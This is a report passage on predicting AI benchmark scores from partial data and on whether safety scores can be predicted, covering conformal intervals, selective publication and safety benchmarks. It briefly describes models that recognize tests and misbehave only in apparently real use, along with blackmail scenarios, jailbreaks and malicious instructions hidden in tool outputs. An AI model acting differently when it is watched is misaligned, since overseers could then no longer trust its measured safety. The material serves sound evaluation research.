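A laboratory can also run a random part of the target benchmark and use older models' answers to make the result more precise. Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026), in *CollabEval*, use a matrix with one row per model and one column per question. They predict the new model's missing answers by low-rank completion and then correct the predictions using the answers it did give:

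estimate = average prediction over all questions + average of (actual − predicted) over the answered questions.

For example, suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and the new model answers 100 random ones and gets 70% right. The completed matrix predicts 75% on those 100 questions and 72% on all 1,000. The estimate is 72 + (70 − 75) = 67%. The 100 questions are predicted to be 3 points easier than the full set, so the formula subtracts 3 points from the 70%. Filling in the 900 missing answers with predictions would give 71.5%, even though the predictions were 5 points too high on the questions the model answered.

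A prediction for an answered question must not use the answer itself, or the prediction would look too accurate. Fisch and colleagues therefore divide the answered questions into groups, hide one group's answers at a time, and predict them from the rest of the matrix.

In large samples, the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, as long as the questions are a random sample and the choice of which ones to run doesn't depend on their content. This is true for the same reason as in doubly robust estimation with known propensities. Better predictions only make the estimate more precise. On five text-generation benchmarks, adding predictions made confidence intervals up to 30% narrower than using the new model's answers alone. Narrowing an interval by 30% without predictions would take about twice as many questions.

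If some bias is acceptable, the evaluator can choose the questions instead of drawing them at random. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) choose questions with a high ratio of mutual information with the full score to mutual information with the questions already chosen. Suppose one candidate shares 0.35 units of information with the full score and 0.30 with the chosen questions, while another shares 0.20 and 0.05. The ratios are about 1.2 and 4, so the rule selects the second candidate. Mutual information is a sensible measure here because it relates each question to the score the evaluator wants to predict.

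They then predict the full score with kernel ridge regression, which has the form

score = Σ αᵢ (x·xᵢ + 1)².

Here x lists the new model's results on the chosen questions, xᵢ lists those of older model i, and a penalized fit determines the weights αᵢ. Squaring makes the formula depend on pairs of questions, so two particular correct answers together can count for more than the sum of their separate effects. With 5% of the questions and results from 30 older models, Bowyer and colleagues got smaller errors and more accurate rankings than earlier methods did on benchmarks from two public leaderboards. Kernel ridge regression also improved two of the earlier methods when it replaced their prediction step. The advantage disappeared when very few older models had results.

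Learned methods suit uses such as tracking many checkpoints of a model during training, which Bowyer and colleagues mention, since the checkpoints may well resemble models in the data. For a model that may set a record, the corrected random sample is safer, because most learned methods lost their advantage on stronger models in the tests by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt.

Even a small random sample of the target benchmark reduces several risks. The new model's answers will reflect any training aimed at this kind of task and any weakness that no other benchmark measures. How developers chose which older scores to publish also matters less. In CollabEval, misleading data on older models worsen the predictions, which widens the interval but doesn't shift the estimate. The main limit is sample size. With ten long agent tasks and a success rate of 70%, the standard error is about 14 points, and confidence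 intervals based on large-sample theory are unreliable.

### What makes a score predictable

A laboratory that skips a benchmark needs to know whether the predicted score is likely to be accurate. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible influences on BenchPress's error. They tested some by comparing errors across benchmarks or models, and others by hiding part of the evidence and checking whether predictions got worse. Eight of the 16 influences had a significant effect on both absolute and percentage errors.

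| Factor | Effect on the error |
|---|---|
| Scores on the target benchmark are widely spread | Larger |
| More models have a score on the target benchmark | Smaller |
| Another benchmark correlates with it at 0.85 or more | Smaller |
| The target model is a reasoning model | Smaller |
| The target model has high scores | Smaller |
| Another model correlates with it at 0.95 or more | Smaller |
| More of the target model's scores are known | Smaller |
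| The training models are more recent | Smaller |

Some of these effects are partly due to arithmetic. A narrow spread of scores keeps errors small even when the predictor has no skill. Strong models' scores may also be easier to predict because an error of 0.3 on BenchPress's logit scale is about 7.5 points for a score of 50% but only 1.4 points for a score of 95%.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested how prediction error on 23 well-covered benchmarks changed with the number of models that had a known score on the target benchmark. The median error was 5.8 points with five known scores, 5.0 with ten and 4.7 with twenty, so most of the reduction came from going from five to ten.

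Hiding every other benchmark in the target's category, such as the other mathematics tests for a mathematics benchmark, did not significantly change the prediction error. Known scores on other coding tests therefore don't by themselves make a prediction for a coding benchmark reliable.

A high correlation is also weak evidence when few models have taken both benchmarks. In the matrix, GDPval, a test of professional work, and WideSearch, a test of web search, have a correlation of 0.99, but only five models have taken both. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a correlation beyond ±0.95 about 1.3% of the time. A search through 100 unrelated candidates would find at least one correlation that strong about three times in four. The number of shared models should therefore appear next to any correlation used to justify a prediction.

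### A reliability score

Zeng and Papailiopoulos combine these signals into a risk score for each prediction. They train a small neural network to estimate the size of BenchPress's error from two kinds of input. The first is how much predictions for the same cell differ across penalties and methods. The second is how much support the matrix provides, including the number of known scores in the cell's row and column and the strongest correlations with other models and benchmarks. They train the network on other hidden cells, so it never uses the true score of the cell it is rating.

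Sorting the predictions by this risk score separates better ones from worse ones.

| Predictions kept, lowest risk first | Median absolute error |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.83 |
| 40% | 2.51 |
| 60% | 3.10 |
| 100% | 4.63 |

The 1.83-point error for the most trusted fifth doesn't necessarily show that these predictions distinguish well between models. The network's inputs include the spread of scores on the target benchmark, so it can assign a low risk to benchmarks on which all models score about the same. Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't report how well the benchmark's average would predict the same cells. A buyer comparing two models should check that the predicted gap between them is large relative to the errors on that benchmark.

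### Conformal prediction intervals

A risk score ranks predictions, but making a decision usually requires a range of plausible scores. Conformal calibration uses past errors to turn a risk score into an interval. For each calibration cell, we divide the size of the error by the cell's risk score. If 90% of these ratios are at most 3, the interval for a new prediction is the predicted score plus or minus 3 times the prediction's risk score. A risk score of 2 then gives ±6 points, and a risk score of 6 gives ±18.

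The method doesn't require a bell curve. Suppose we have nine calibration ratios, and the calibration cells and the new cell are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If we sort all ten ratios by size, the new one is equally likely to take any of the ten places, so it has a one in ten chance of being the largest. An interval based on the largest of the nine known ratios therefore contains the new score with a probability of at least 90%.

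Zeng and Papailiopoulos calibrate the intervals for each group of hidden cells using the errors in the other groups. The next table gives the full width of these intervals, in points, for the combined risk score and for versions that use only one kind of input.

| Inputs to the risk score | 80% interval | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between predictors | 19.40 | 27.43 | 36.36 |
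| Support in the matrix | 20.39 | 29.18 | 38.75 |
| Both | 19.56 | 27.01 | 35.43 |

A 90% interval of typical width extends 13.5 points on either side of the prediction, nearly three times the median error. If the errors followed a bell curve with the same median error, the interval would extend about 11.3 points on either side. The few very large misses probably account for the extra width. Intervals this wide can distinguish a weak model from a strong one, but rarely one frontier model from another.

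The 90% is also an average over all cells. If 90% of the cells belong to ordinary models with 94% coverage, and the rest belong to record-setting models with 54% coverage, overall coverage is still 90%. An evaluator who mostly uses predictions for new frontier models should check coverage on those models separately.

### Why withheld scores can break the guarantee

Calibration uses published scores, but the predictions are for missing ones. If developers choose which scores to publish, the two groups are not exchangeable.

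The earlier example, in which a developer publishes only scores above the best possible prediction, t, shows how badly this can fail. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the predictor learns to predict t + 4.0, and an interval of ±4.2 points around that prediction, from t − 0.2 to t + 8.2, contains 90% of the published scores. Every withheld score is below t, so only about 4% of them fall inside the interval. If the interval were tested on published scores hidden from the predictor, it would still contain about 90% of them.

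Weaker selection reduces the interval's coverage less. If the developer publishes 90% of the scores above t and 50% of those below it, the interval contains about 85% of the withheld scores.

Calibrating on a random audit of the missing cells avoids the problem, because the audited cells are exchangeable with the ones still missing. By the ranking argument above, nine audited cells are enough for a 90% interval, but the interval depends on the largest of the nine errors, so it will vary a lot from one audit to the next.

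### A worked decision

Suppose a company will deploy a new coding model only if it would score at least 70 on a benchmark of 500 agent tasks. The full test costs $3,000. Deploying a model below the threshold would cost the company $40,000, and rejecting one that meets it would cost $20,000. BenchPress predicts a score of 78, with a 90% interval from 64.5 to 91.5.

The interval contains the threshold of 70, so the prediction alone doesn't establish whether the true score reaches it. If the error follows a bell curve, a 90% interval of ±13.5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8.2. The chance that the true score is below 70 is then 16.5%, and deploying without a test has an expected loss of 0.165 × $40,000 = $6,600. The test costs less than that, so the company should run it. The next table shows the same calculation for other predictions with the same interval width.

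| Predicted score | Decision without a test | Chance of being wrong | Expected loss | Run the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Reject | 3.4% | $700 | No |
| 65 | Reject | 27% | $5,400 | Yes |
| 78 | Deploy | 16.5% | $6,600 | Yes |
| 85 | Deploy | 3.4% | $1,400 | No |

The test is worth its cost for predicted scores between about 61 and 82. The range extends further above the threshold than below it because wrongly deploying a model costs more than wrongly rejecting one. If the test cost $10,000, the company would skip it in all four cases.

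The company could also start with 50 random tasks for $300. The score on those tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, and the company can combine it with the prediction, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. If the model solves 40 of the 50 tasks, the combined estimate is 79.3 with a standard deviation of 4.8. The chance of a true score below 70 falls to about 3%, and the expected loss falls to $1,100. That is less than the $2,700 it would cost to run the other 450 tasks, so the company can stop and deploy. If the model solves only 38 tasks, the expected loss is about $3,300, and the company should finish the test.

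These results depend on the interval being correct. If selective publication makes the prediction of 85 too high by 4 points, the chance of a true score below 70 is 9%, the expected loss is $3,600, and the test becomes worthwhile. It is therefore sensible to repeat the calculation with a few plausible biases before skipping a test. A full test may also be worth more than calculated because, unlike a predicted total, it can show which tasks the model fails.

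### Publishing predicted scores

Anyone who publishes predicted scores should make sure that readers can't mistake them for measurements. The following rules would help.

1. Write "predicted" next to the number itself, not just in a footnote. A footnote is easily lost when others copy the number.
2. Give the interval and its level, and state whether the calibration used published scores or a random audit. For the example above, the entry could read "78 (predicted; 90% interval 64.5–91.5, calibrated on published scores)".
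3. List the inputs: the model's known scores with their sources and test settings, the version and date of the score matrix, and the prediction method. Readers can then check whether a probe score came from an unusual setup or whether the matrix predates similar models.
4. Don't rank models by predicted scores when the predicted gap is small compared with its uncertainty, and don't announce a record based on a prediction.
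5. Keep predicted scores out of the matrix used for later predictions. They contain no new measurement of the model, but a predictor would treat them as additional evidence.
6. When someone runs the test, publish the measured score and keep the old prediction next to it. Over time, these pairs will show how accurate the predictions are for scores that were really missing.

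## Whether safety scores can be predicted

The prediction errors reported so far come almost entirely from capability tests. Only one of the 133 benchmarks in the BenchPress matrix, the safety suite of the OLMES evaluation framework, has "safety" in its name. Even if all 84 models had a score on it, those scores would make up only 3% of the 2,604 known scores, so the overall median error of 4.63 points is almost no evidence of how well safety scores can be predicted.

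The safety suite looks hard to predict from other benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the best single predictor of each benchmark among the others. For the median benchmark, the best predictor has a correlation of 0.97. For the safety suite, it is the coding test HumanEval, with a correlation of 0.62, the lowest for any benchmark they could compare. A line fitted to HumanEval scores predicts the safety scores with a median error of 5.8 points, measured on the same models used to fit it. Even the 0.62 correlation may be partly due to chance. If only eight models had scores on both tests, about one in ten unrelated benchmarks would correlate that strongly by chance, and HumanEval was the best of many candidates.

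Other safety benchmarks could still make up for this if they were closely related to each other, because a predictor could then shrink a poorly measured correlation toward the average of similar ones. Suppose ten models give a correlation of 0.4 between two benchmarks, with a standard error of 0.3. If similar pairs have correlations of 0.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best combined estimate is about 0.76, and one benchmark would explain 58% of the other's variance. If similar pairs average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the estimate is about 0.33, and one benchmark would explain 11% of the other's variance.

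### Agreement within a concept

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks themselves, which avoids most of the gaps and mixed setups of public score tables. They sorted 17 benchmarks into four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and the other 39 into seven safety concepts, such as refusal, bias and privacy. After dropping eight benchmarks that ranked models unreliably or barely separated them, they calculated the rank correlation of every remaining pair, which measures how similarly two benchmarks order the models.

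Benchmarks for the same capability concept ranked the models similarly, while those for the same safety concept agreed less on average. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks varied widely and were often near or below zero. The main findings held when the researchers separately analyzed models released before and after October 2024.

They also tested agreement on individual questions, using item response theory to estimate the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties. For each pair of benchmarks, they fit the data twice, once with a single ability per AI model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then used each fit to predict a hidden fifth of the answers. The next table shows how much the separate abilities improved AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly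 chosen wrong one.

| Pairs of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both on knowledge | 0.002 |
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Both on reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both on refusal | 0.021 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| One on refusal, one on over-refusal | 0.062 |

All of these gains look small because question difficulty accounts for much of the accuracy in both fits. The last row, for example, pairs refusal benchmarks, which reward a model for declining harmful requests, with over-refusal benchmarks, which penalize it for declining harmless ones. Models that do well on one kind tend to do badly on the other, so a single ability fits such a pair very poorly, yet the gain is only 0.062. The gain for benchmarks that supposedly measure the same safety concept is 0.032, about half as large.

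The scoring method may matter more than the concept a benchmark tests. When Desai and colleagues used a regression to explain why some pairs of benchmarks correlate more than others, a shared answer format had twice the effect of a shared concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they distinguished only between tests graded by a language model and all other tests, a shared concept had no positive effect. A predictor may therefore estimate a reported score better by using results from tests with the same kind of grader, but those results could partly reflect how well a model's writing style suits such graders.

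### False structure from a few models

Several safety benchmarks for agents have scores for only a handful of models, and with so few models, unrelated benchmarks often look related. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) has this problem in its own data. It reports scores for up to 22 models on R-Judge, in which a model judges whether recorded agent runs are unsafe; InjecAgent, which hides malicious instructions in the output of an agent's tools; and AgentHarm, which asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks. A fourth benchmark, AgentDojo, has scores for only five models.

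With 18 models, R-Judge and AgentHarm had a rank correlation of +0.02. Among the first seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off in which models that were better at recognizing harmless runs were also more likely to do harm.

| Pair of benchmarks | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge and InjecAgent | 21 | +0.30 |
| R-Judge and AgentHarm | 18 | +0.02 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | 19 | −0.33 |

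When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was at least 0.5, positive or negative, in a quarter of the sets. This is close to chance, since two unrelated rankings of seven models correlate that strongly 27% of the time, compared with about 4% for 18 models. If a researcher compares four unrelated benchmarks on seven models, at least one of the six pairs will correlate that strongly about 84% of the time.

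A predictor that relied on the false trade-off would do worse than one that ignored it. If the true correlation is zero, using a weight of −0.64 raises the expected squared error, in standardized units, from 1 to 1 + 0.64² = 1.41.

These three correlations give little support for prediction under the shrinkage formula from the start of the report. Their mean square is 0.066, but samples of this size would give about 0.055 even if the true correlations were all zero. That leaves a mean square of about 0.011 for the true correlations, so the best multiplier would be 0.011/0.066, or about 0.17, which shrinks the +0.30 to 0.05. Three correlations are too few for a precise estimate, but even a true correlation of 0.30 would reduce the typical error by only 5%.

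A search for shared factors also found none. Wang and colleagues combined the three safety scores with results on MMLU and GPQA, and the median correlation among the five was 0.22. They then used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is stronger than those that appear in random data of the same size. The five standardized scores have a total variance of 5, and the strongest component accounted for about 2.04 of it. This was below the threshold of 2.18, so they retained no factors. The analysis included only 18 models, so it could easily have missed a moderately strong factor.

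### Scorers and middle-ranked models

The benchmarks in that audit test different behaviors, so perhaps their results should disagree. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) compared five more similar benchmarks, which all ask models harmful questions and take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. They collected answers from 13 open models and marked every answer with each benchmark's scorer, giving 25 combinations of question set and scorer.

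The next table shows how many answers to one benchmark's questions, those of ForbiddenQuestions, each scorer marked as unsafe.

| Scorer | Answers marked unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | about 45% |
| HarmEval | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | about 12% |

The answers were identical in every row. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any reply as unsafe, while JailbreakBench counts a reply as unsafe only if it contains specific harmful details. Predicting 97% for every model on ForbiddenQuestions would give a small median error but would not show which model is safer.

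A predictor cannot fully correct for a strict scorer by subtracting the benchmark's average, because the order of the models changed too, mostly in the middle. Google's Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest models, and two models that other developers had modified to stop them from refusing always ranked among the four least safe. The seven models in between moved much more, and one finance model moved across nine places. The three least stable models had all been retrained for finance or medicine. A predictor can therefore identify very safe and very unsafe models more reliably than it can order the ones in between, where a buyer is more likely to need help.

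Agreement also depended on the type of harm. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the models separately for each category, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.84 for fraud, 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. A fraud result on one benchmark is therefore much better evidence about the same category on another benchmark than a privacy result is. Even the fraud figure may be too high for ordinary commercial models, because the sample included three models without their usual refusals, and a few extreme models can raise the correlation between any two benchmarks.

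### Safety scores that track capability

The main reason for optimism is that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) reported this correlation as a criticism of the benchmarks, because developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. But if a safety score mostly reflects capability, a predictor can estimate it from the many capability scores that developers already publish.

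Later work supports this for some benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. For example, accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. BBQ measures bias with questions about ambiguous situations. A model might be told that Maria and John go to the gym and be asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a wrong answer lowers the score whether it comes from careless reading or prejudice.

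Privacy and unsafe-behavior scores have strong negative correlations with capability. A regression can handle this with a negative weight, but BenchPress has more difficulty. Suppose a model is 1.5 standard deviations above average overall, and a safety test correlates at −0.8 with general capability. The best prediction from capability is −1.2. BenchPress starts from the model's average, +1.5, so its hidden factors have to supply a correction of −2.7. With few known scores, the penalty on those factors would keep the correction too small.

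The formula behind a safety score can also determine whether it tracks capability. On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU when they used the benchmark's official score, F1, which combines the share of unsafe runs a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. When they used the share of harmless runs that a model correctly clears, the correlation was 0.16. A program that labels every run as unsafe gets an F1 of 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models. Even an accurate prediction of F1 could therefore reveal little about whether a model can tell safe runs from unsafe ones.

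Capability predicted behavior much less well than it predicted knowledge. Wang and colleagues combined MMLU and GPQA into one capability score and compared it with three other results, first on their original models and then on a larger set.

| Result | Original models | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Completing customer-service tasks | +0.60 | – |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
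| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass refusals) | +0.08 | +0.34 |

The larger set had about 40 models, and neither change between the columns was statistically significant. Even so, a correlation of 0.34 explains only 12% of the variance in ranks. The more capable models avoided blackmail or leaks in anywhere from 1% to 100% of fictional scenarios, depending on the model.

If capability scores predicted a safety test's results almost perfectly, running the test would add little information. Laboratories run safety tests largely to measure the variation that capability scores don't explain, and a predictor based on capability cannot estimate that variation.

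It may be possible to predict safety scores from other safety tests instead. Low correlations don't necessarily mean that the benchmarks are bad because, as Desai and colleagues point out, many safety concepts may have several real dimensions. A predictor could in principle learn each one. In a complete table of 53 models and 39 safety benchmarks, each extra factor would require estimating about 90 new quantities from 2,067 scores. By the earlier rule of thumb, a factor would be worth including if it explained more than about 4% of the noise variance. Public tables have far fewer safety scores, so including the same factor could make predictions worse even if it is real. None of the three studies hid whole benchmark scores and tried to predict them, but others could do so with the data that Desai and colleagues have released.

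The most promising pair in the agent study was AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, which both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. After adjusting for capability, their correlation across 19 models was 0.72, enough to explain about half of the variance in ranks. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97 when Wang and colleagues resampled whole developers.

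### Jumps between releases

Capability usually changes gradually between releases, but a developer can quickly change a specific safety behavior by training the model on examples of it. Removing refusals, as in the modified models in the harm comparison, doesn't require making a model more or less capable. A predictor that uses only capability scores can't detect such changes.

Among models with similar capability, Wang and colleagues found large safety differences between developers. These differences accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in blackmail and leaks, and more than half in jailbreak resistance. Each developer had only a few models, so these shares are uncertain. Still, they suggest that a safety predictor should consider who made the model, even though this matters little for BenchPress's mostly capability-based predictions.

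But even the same developer's previous model can be a poor guide. Wang and colleagues measured an AgentHarm score of 0.78 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, on a scale where 1 is safest, but only 0.39 for Llama 3.3 70B, a later model of the same size. Using the older score as the forecast would have given an error of 39 points on a 100-point scale. The drop would also have been hard to predict from other scores, which changed little. GPQA went from 47% to 50%, and InjecAgent from 0.35 to 0.31.

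A score can also fall because a model recognizes the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in half of the scenarios that it takes to be real and in none that it takes to be tests. If it recognizes half of the test scenarios, its measured rate of misbehavior is 25%. If the next version recognizes 90% of them, the measured rate is 5%, although its behavior in real use hasn't changed. A predictor trained on such results would predict low rates for models that are good at recognizing tests. Running more of the same scenarios would not reveal the problem, since the model could recognize those too.

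### Rare, severe failures

The usual error measures work badly when failures are rare and serious. Suppose 19 of 20 models never leak a customer's password, and the other does in 30% of tasks. Predicting a rate of zero for every model gives a median error of 0 and an average error of only 1.5 percentage points, but misses the one model that leaks passwords. Shrinking predictions toward the average makes such misses more likely.

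Small differences in a score can also mean large differences in risk. Two models that behave safely in 99.9% and 99.0% of tasks are less than a point apart, well within the errors of any predictor described here. Over a million tasks, the first fails about 1,000 times and the second about 10,000 times. Averages also don't measure how serious the failures are. A model that is mildly rude in 2% of tests gets a lower safety score than one that gives working instructions for a weapon in 0.5% of them.

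Direct testing can also miss rare failures. A model that fails on one in 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of passing a test of 100 random tasks without a failure. Even after 300 random tasks without a failure, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. They therefore also need to search for the situations most likely to cause rare failures. Any failure they find is direct evidence of a problem, which a predicted score cannot provide.

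### Tests run only on suspect models

Laboratories may reserve expensive safety tests for models they already consider risky. Suppose that 20 of 100 models are risky and fail a test 30% of the time on average, while the other 80 fail 5% of the time. The true average is 10%. If evaluators test 90% of the risky models and 10% of the others, the average among tested models is about 22%. A predictor that uses this average will make most untested models look more dangerous than they are.

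This bias works in the opposite direction from the one created when developers withhold bad results. A table could contain both biases, in which case even the direction of the overall error would be unknown. A predictor can correct for the evaluators' choice if they base it on a published score, such as a biology score, but not if they base it on a worrying private conversation with the model.

Developers' choice of tests creates a similar problem. According to Desai and colleagues, developers of recent commercial models often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result. Because that score mostly tracks reasoning, it is a poor basis for predicting scores on other bias tests.

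A safety score may also cover only some of a benchmark's items. On InjecAgent, the share of usable answers ranged from 39% to 100%, and weaker models tended to have fewer. Llama 3.1 8B gave usable answers to 116 of 300 items and resisted the attack in 32% of those. Its resistance rate over all 300 would be 12% if every unusable answer counted as a successful attack and 74% if every one counted as safe. A table that lists only the 32% omits this range. AgentHarm has a related problem, because an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models, possibly in part because it couldn't complete the tasks. A more capable successor that attempted the same tasks could score much worse.

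### What to predict and what to measure

Predictions can help a laboratory decide which safety tests to run first. The next table suggests where they are good enough for that purpose.

| Safety score | Suggested use of a prediction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that closely track capability, such as BBQ accuracy | Rough estimate for a model's profile | Many capability scores are available as inputs |
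| A second test of compliance with harmful requests | Choosing which models to test first | Such tests can agree well, but the estimates are uncertain |
| Over-refusal, when refusal scores are known | Choosing which models to test first | The two have a strong inverse relation |
| Privacy, hate and political campaigning | None, measure the score | Benchmarks disagree about which models are safer |
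| Resistance to malicious instructions in tool output | None, measure the score | No other safety score has proved to be a good guide |
| Blackmail and leaks | None, measure and search for failures | Rates vary widely between similarly capable models, and models may recognize the tests |
| Rare failures that could cause severe harm | None, measure and search for failures | A small error in the score can hide a large risk |

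Even in the first three rows, a low predicted risk shouldn't exempt a model from a test that its release depends on. Suppose a laboratory will skip a test only if the chance that the model is worse than some limit is at most 1 in 10,000. By the ranking argument behind conformal intervals, the laboratory would need at least 9,999 past prediction errors from comparable cases to guarantee this without further assumptions. The whole BenchPress matrix has 2,604 scores, and hardly any of them are for safety.

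Predictions are easier to justify during development. A laboratory with 50 training checkpoints could run a cheap refusal test on all of them and use the results to predict their scores on a more expensive test. It could then run the expensive test on the checkpoints with the worst predicted scores, plus a few chosen at random to show whether the predictions miss dangerous checkpoints. The laboratory would still run the full set of safety tests on the version it plans to release, and repeat them after any further safety training.
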